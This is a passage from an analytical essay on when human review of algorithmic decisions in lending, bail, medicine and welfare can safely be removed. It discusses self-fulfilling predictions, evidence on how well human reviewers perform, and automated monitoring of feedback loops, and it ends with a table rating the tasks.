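These figures are based on the assumption that nobody would ever notice the harm without a trial. That assumption is extreme, but less so when a harmful system can improve its own score. Delay is therefore a strong argument against a trial when there is already good evidence about outcomes, but a weak one when there is only a backtest.

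This argument also mainly supports adopting the system, which a hospital can do while its doctors keep the power to overrule it. It supports taking that power away only if the doctors' interventions lead to more deaths.

### What a reviewer of single cases can do

Even if the accuracy argument fails for some task, human oversight may not help. A loan officer who checks a model's decisions one at a time can see from the file that an applicant has a high predicted risk, but not that last year's predictions raised interest rates and pushed similar borrowers into default. King and Mertens point out that neither people nor machines get any signal that something is wrong when predictions are self-fulfilling, because the predictions turn out to be true.

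Reviewers also struggle to catch ordinary mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that most people can't reliably do what those policies require. Some reviewers trust the algorithm too much. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were right about three times as often as they were. Others make decisions worse by overruling the algorithm. American judges often detain defendants whose risk scores favor release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's advice to reviewers has not reliably helped, and in some studies it made them more likely to trust bad advice. Training can reduce people's tendency to defer to an algorithm, but doesn't eliminate it.

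Green thinks part of the problem is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. The legal rules can also be contradictory. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, even though a score that never changes a sentence serves no purpose.

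Green's evidence is from 2021 or earlier and often concerns weaker systems than today's. Still, the update by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with generative AI also tend to do worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Performativity can explain away only some of these results, because the mistakes are real in experiments with fixed answers. A good intervention can look like a mistake only in the field, as the oncologists' interventions did at the cancer centre.

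Green also argues that ineffective review does harm, because it makes a bad algorithm seem safe and shifts the blame when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the suppliers were responsible for its use, but the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

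Green still rejects simply removing human oversight. He wants government agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that any human review of its decisions works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

### What people can add

People can be useful when they know things that the system doesn't, as in the advising programme that raised graduation rates at Georgia State University. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of the programme's five advisers, who held 5,269 meetings with students. The warning software relied on administrative data, but the advisers also heard about students' money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

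To test whether the advisers used this knowledge, the researchers compared students who would look alike to an algorithm. If the advisers had relied only on the data available to the algorithm, students who got a particular kind of help should have had similar grades and dropout rates to those who didn't. For five of the 20 kinds of help, the results differed. The researchers estimate that about two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted using information an algorithm would lack. The test can't prove that the help worked, because an adviser might correctly spot a struggling student and then give useless advice.

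Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the randomised trial with significant benefits, so the programme's success may be hard to repeat. Much of the help consisted of talking to advisers, and removing them would remove that help too.

A second opinion is useful only if it is independent. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. Berger and colleagues similarly found that separate judgements beat ordinary AI advice. An institution that wants a real check should hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own.

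Disagreement between people also reveals outcomes that a fixed rule would hide, but software can reveal them too by making some decisions at random. Differences in values are harder to replace. Zezulka and Genin cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that a public office works best when some staff are keen to help, others are strict about the rules, and they learn from arguing with each other. She thinks replacing them with machines would impose a "moral monoculture".

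Zezulka and Genin also point to a research contest to predict how children and their families would fare. None of the 160 entries was very accurate, and they all made errors on the same families. Zezulka and Genin take this as a sign that some cases need human discretion. This is weak evidence, because the contest didn't test whether people would have judged those families better.

People can also stop a system, though the pressure often comes from outside the institution. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, which said the tool had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. As Wang and colleagues recount, Andrew Wong's team measured an AUC of 0.63 in 2021, and Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after critical news reports. But a low AUC can mislead outsiders too, if doctors were preventing the sepsis that the tool predicted.

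The Dutch government used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud and wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data. The parents had no effective way to challenge the decisions, and nobody stepped in early enough. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

### Could software do the monitoring?

Software can detect a feedback loop across a population more easily than a reviewer can, because the loop shows up in totals and not in single files. Fybish and Susnjak describe several methods. One tracks a model's performance separately for different groups of people. Another keeps a comparison group whose treatment the model doesn't influence, like the patients whose warnings the invented hospital hid. A third, called CheckerBoard, deliberately misclassifies some cases to test whether the model is causing a change in the data.

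The last two are hard to justify when a wrong decision could take someone's life or liberty, so a person with authority has to decide whether the knowledge is worth the risk. Somebody also has to choose what the software should monitor, since tracking only the AUC would miss the harm at the cancer centre. A second AI model can check the first one's decisions, but current models often make the same mistakes.

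Supporters of automation could also automate the decision to stop using a model. For example, a hospital's software could switch off a model whenever patients treated on its advice did clearly worse than a comparison group. This could be faster than a committee, and nobody would need to review individual cases. But it covers only harms that someone thought to measure, and staff must be able to take over when the model stops. Automated monitoring can therefore replace much of the checking, but people still have to decide what counts as harm and what to do about it.

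### Where the main positions differ

Wang and colleagues set out the case for automation, which rests on measured performance, before criticising it. Supporters argue that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and that people seldom have to state exactly what they are trying to achieve. They also say that traditional rules, such as an income limit for welfare payments, are crude, and that officials rarely test whether they work. An algorithm applies the same standard to everyone and has a stated target. The strongest point is about testing, because a computer's decisions are easier to record and randomise than a person's, but this supports automation only where institutions run the tests.

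Wang and colleagues take the opposite view of systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight important ones, including tools for bail, hiring and lending. They looked for seven flaws. Several are effects like those described in earlier sections, such as decisions that change outcomes, records that leave out rejected applicants, and people who game the system. The others include measuring the wrong thing, unequal accuracy across groups, and the lack of a proper appeal. Wang and colleagues found at least some evidence of every flaw in every system, and conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

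More than half of Wang and colleagues' 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute largely to company secrecy and a lack of research. This supports putting the burden of proof on developers, who hold the data, but it is weaker support for assuming that an untested system does more harm than the people it would replace. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. One alternative they suggest is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which would also show how a random sample of qualified applicants turned out. Their argument doesn't apply to reading scans, which involves no prediction about the future.

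Zezulka and Genin think that automated decisions may work well in typical cases. They want models to predict what would happen under each option, and people to argue about which outcome is best. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) focus more on responsibility. They argue that a system that shapes the outcomes it predicts creates new duties for its developers, the institutions that use it and regulators.

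Fybish and Susnjak propose basing the level of human involvement on ratings of how strongly a model's predictions influence the data and how serious the consequences of that influence are. If the influence is weak and the consequences are minor or moderate, as with forecasts of retail demand, ordinary monitoring is enough. If the influence is strong but the consequences are minor, as with computer-controlled characters in a video game, the developer can rely on automatic retraining. If the consequences are serious, as in credit scoring, people should govern the system and redesign it where necessary rather than rely on automatic retraining.

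This is a sensible way to start, but Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and they illustrate the scheme with examples rather than testing it. They give bail models only a medium rating for influence because a judge makes the final decision. The model would have more influence without the judge, so an institution considering removing human oversight should rate the system as it would be afterwards. The ratings also leave out how important a prediction is overall. A hurricane forecast gets a low rating for consequences because it can't change the storm, although many lives may depend on the forecast. A low rating is therefore no reason to stop checking that a model works.

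Green would let an algorithm make most or all of the decisions only if it is trustworthy and the decisions require little discretion. That rules out automating many decisions in courts and social services, even if the algorithm does well in backtests.

The table below covers only the removal of human review of individual cases. In every row, someone still needs to monitor the system as a whole.

| Task | What using the system can change | How far a good backtest supports removing case review |
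|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rain or earthquake aftershocks | People's preparations, but not the event | Strongly |
| Reading a scan for a tumour already there | Later training records, but not the tumour | Fairly strongly, if biopsies or follow-up confirm a sample of the readings |
| Forecasting demand for shop goods | Sales, to a small extent | Fairly strongly, since mistakes mostly cost money |
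| Recommending music | Listeners' tastes | Weakly, but mistakes cost little |
| Approving loans or shortlisting job applicants | How applicants behave, and whose results anyone records | Weakly |
| Deciding on bail | Whether the defendant can offend or miss court, and what anyone finds out | Weakly, and the decision also depends on how one weighs different harms |
| Choosing treatment from a prognosis | Whether the patient recovers | Hardly at all, because the score can rise as patients die |
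| Setting prices or directing traffic across a whole market or town | Prices, congestion and what competitors do | Hardly at all, though reviewing single cases would not reveal the problem either |
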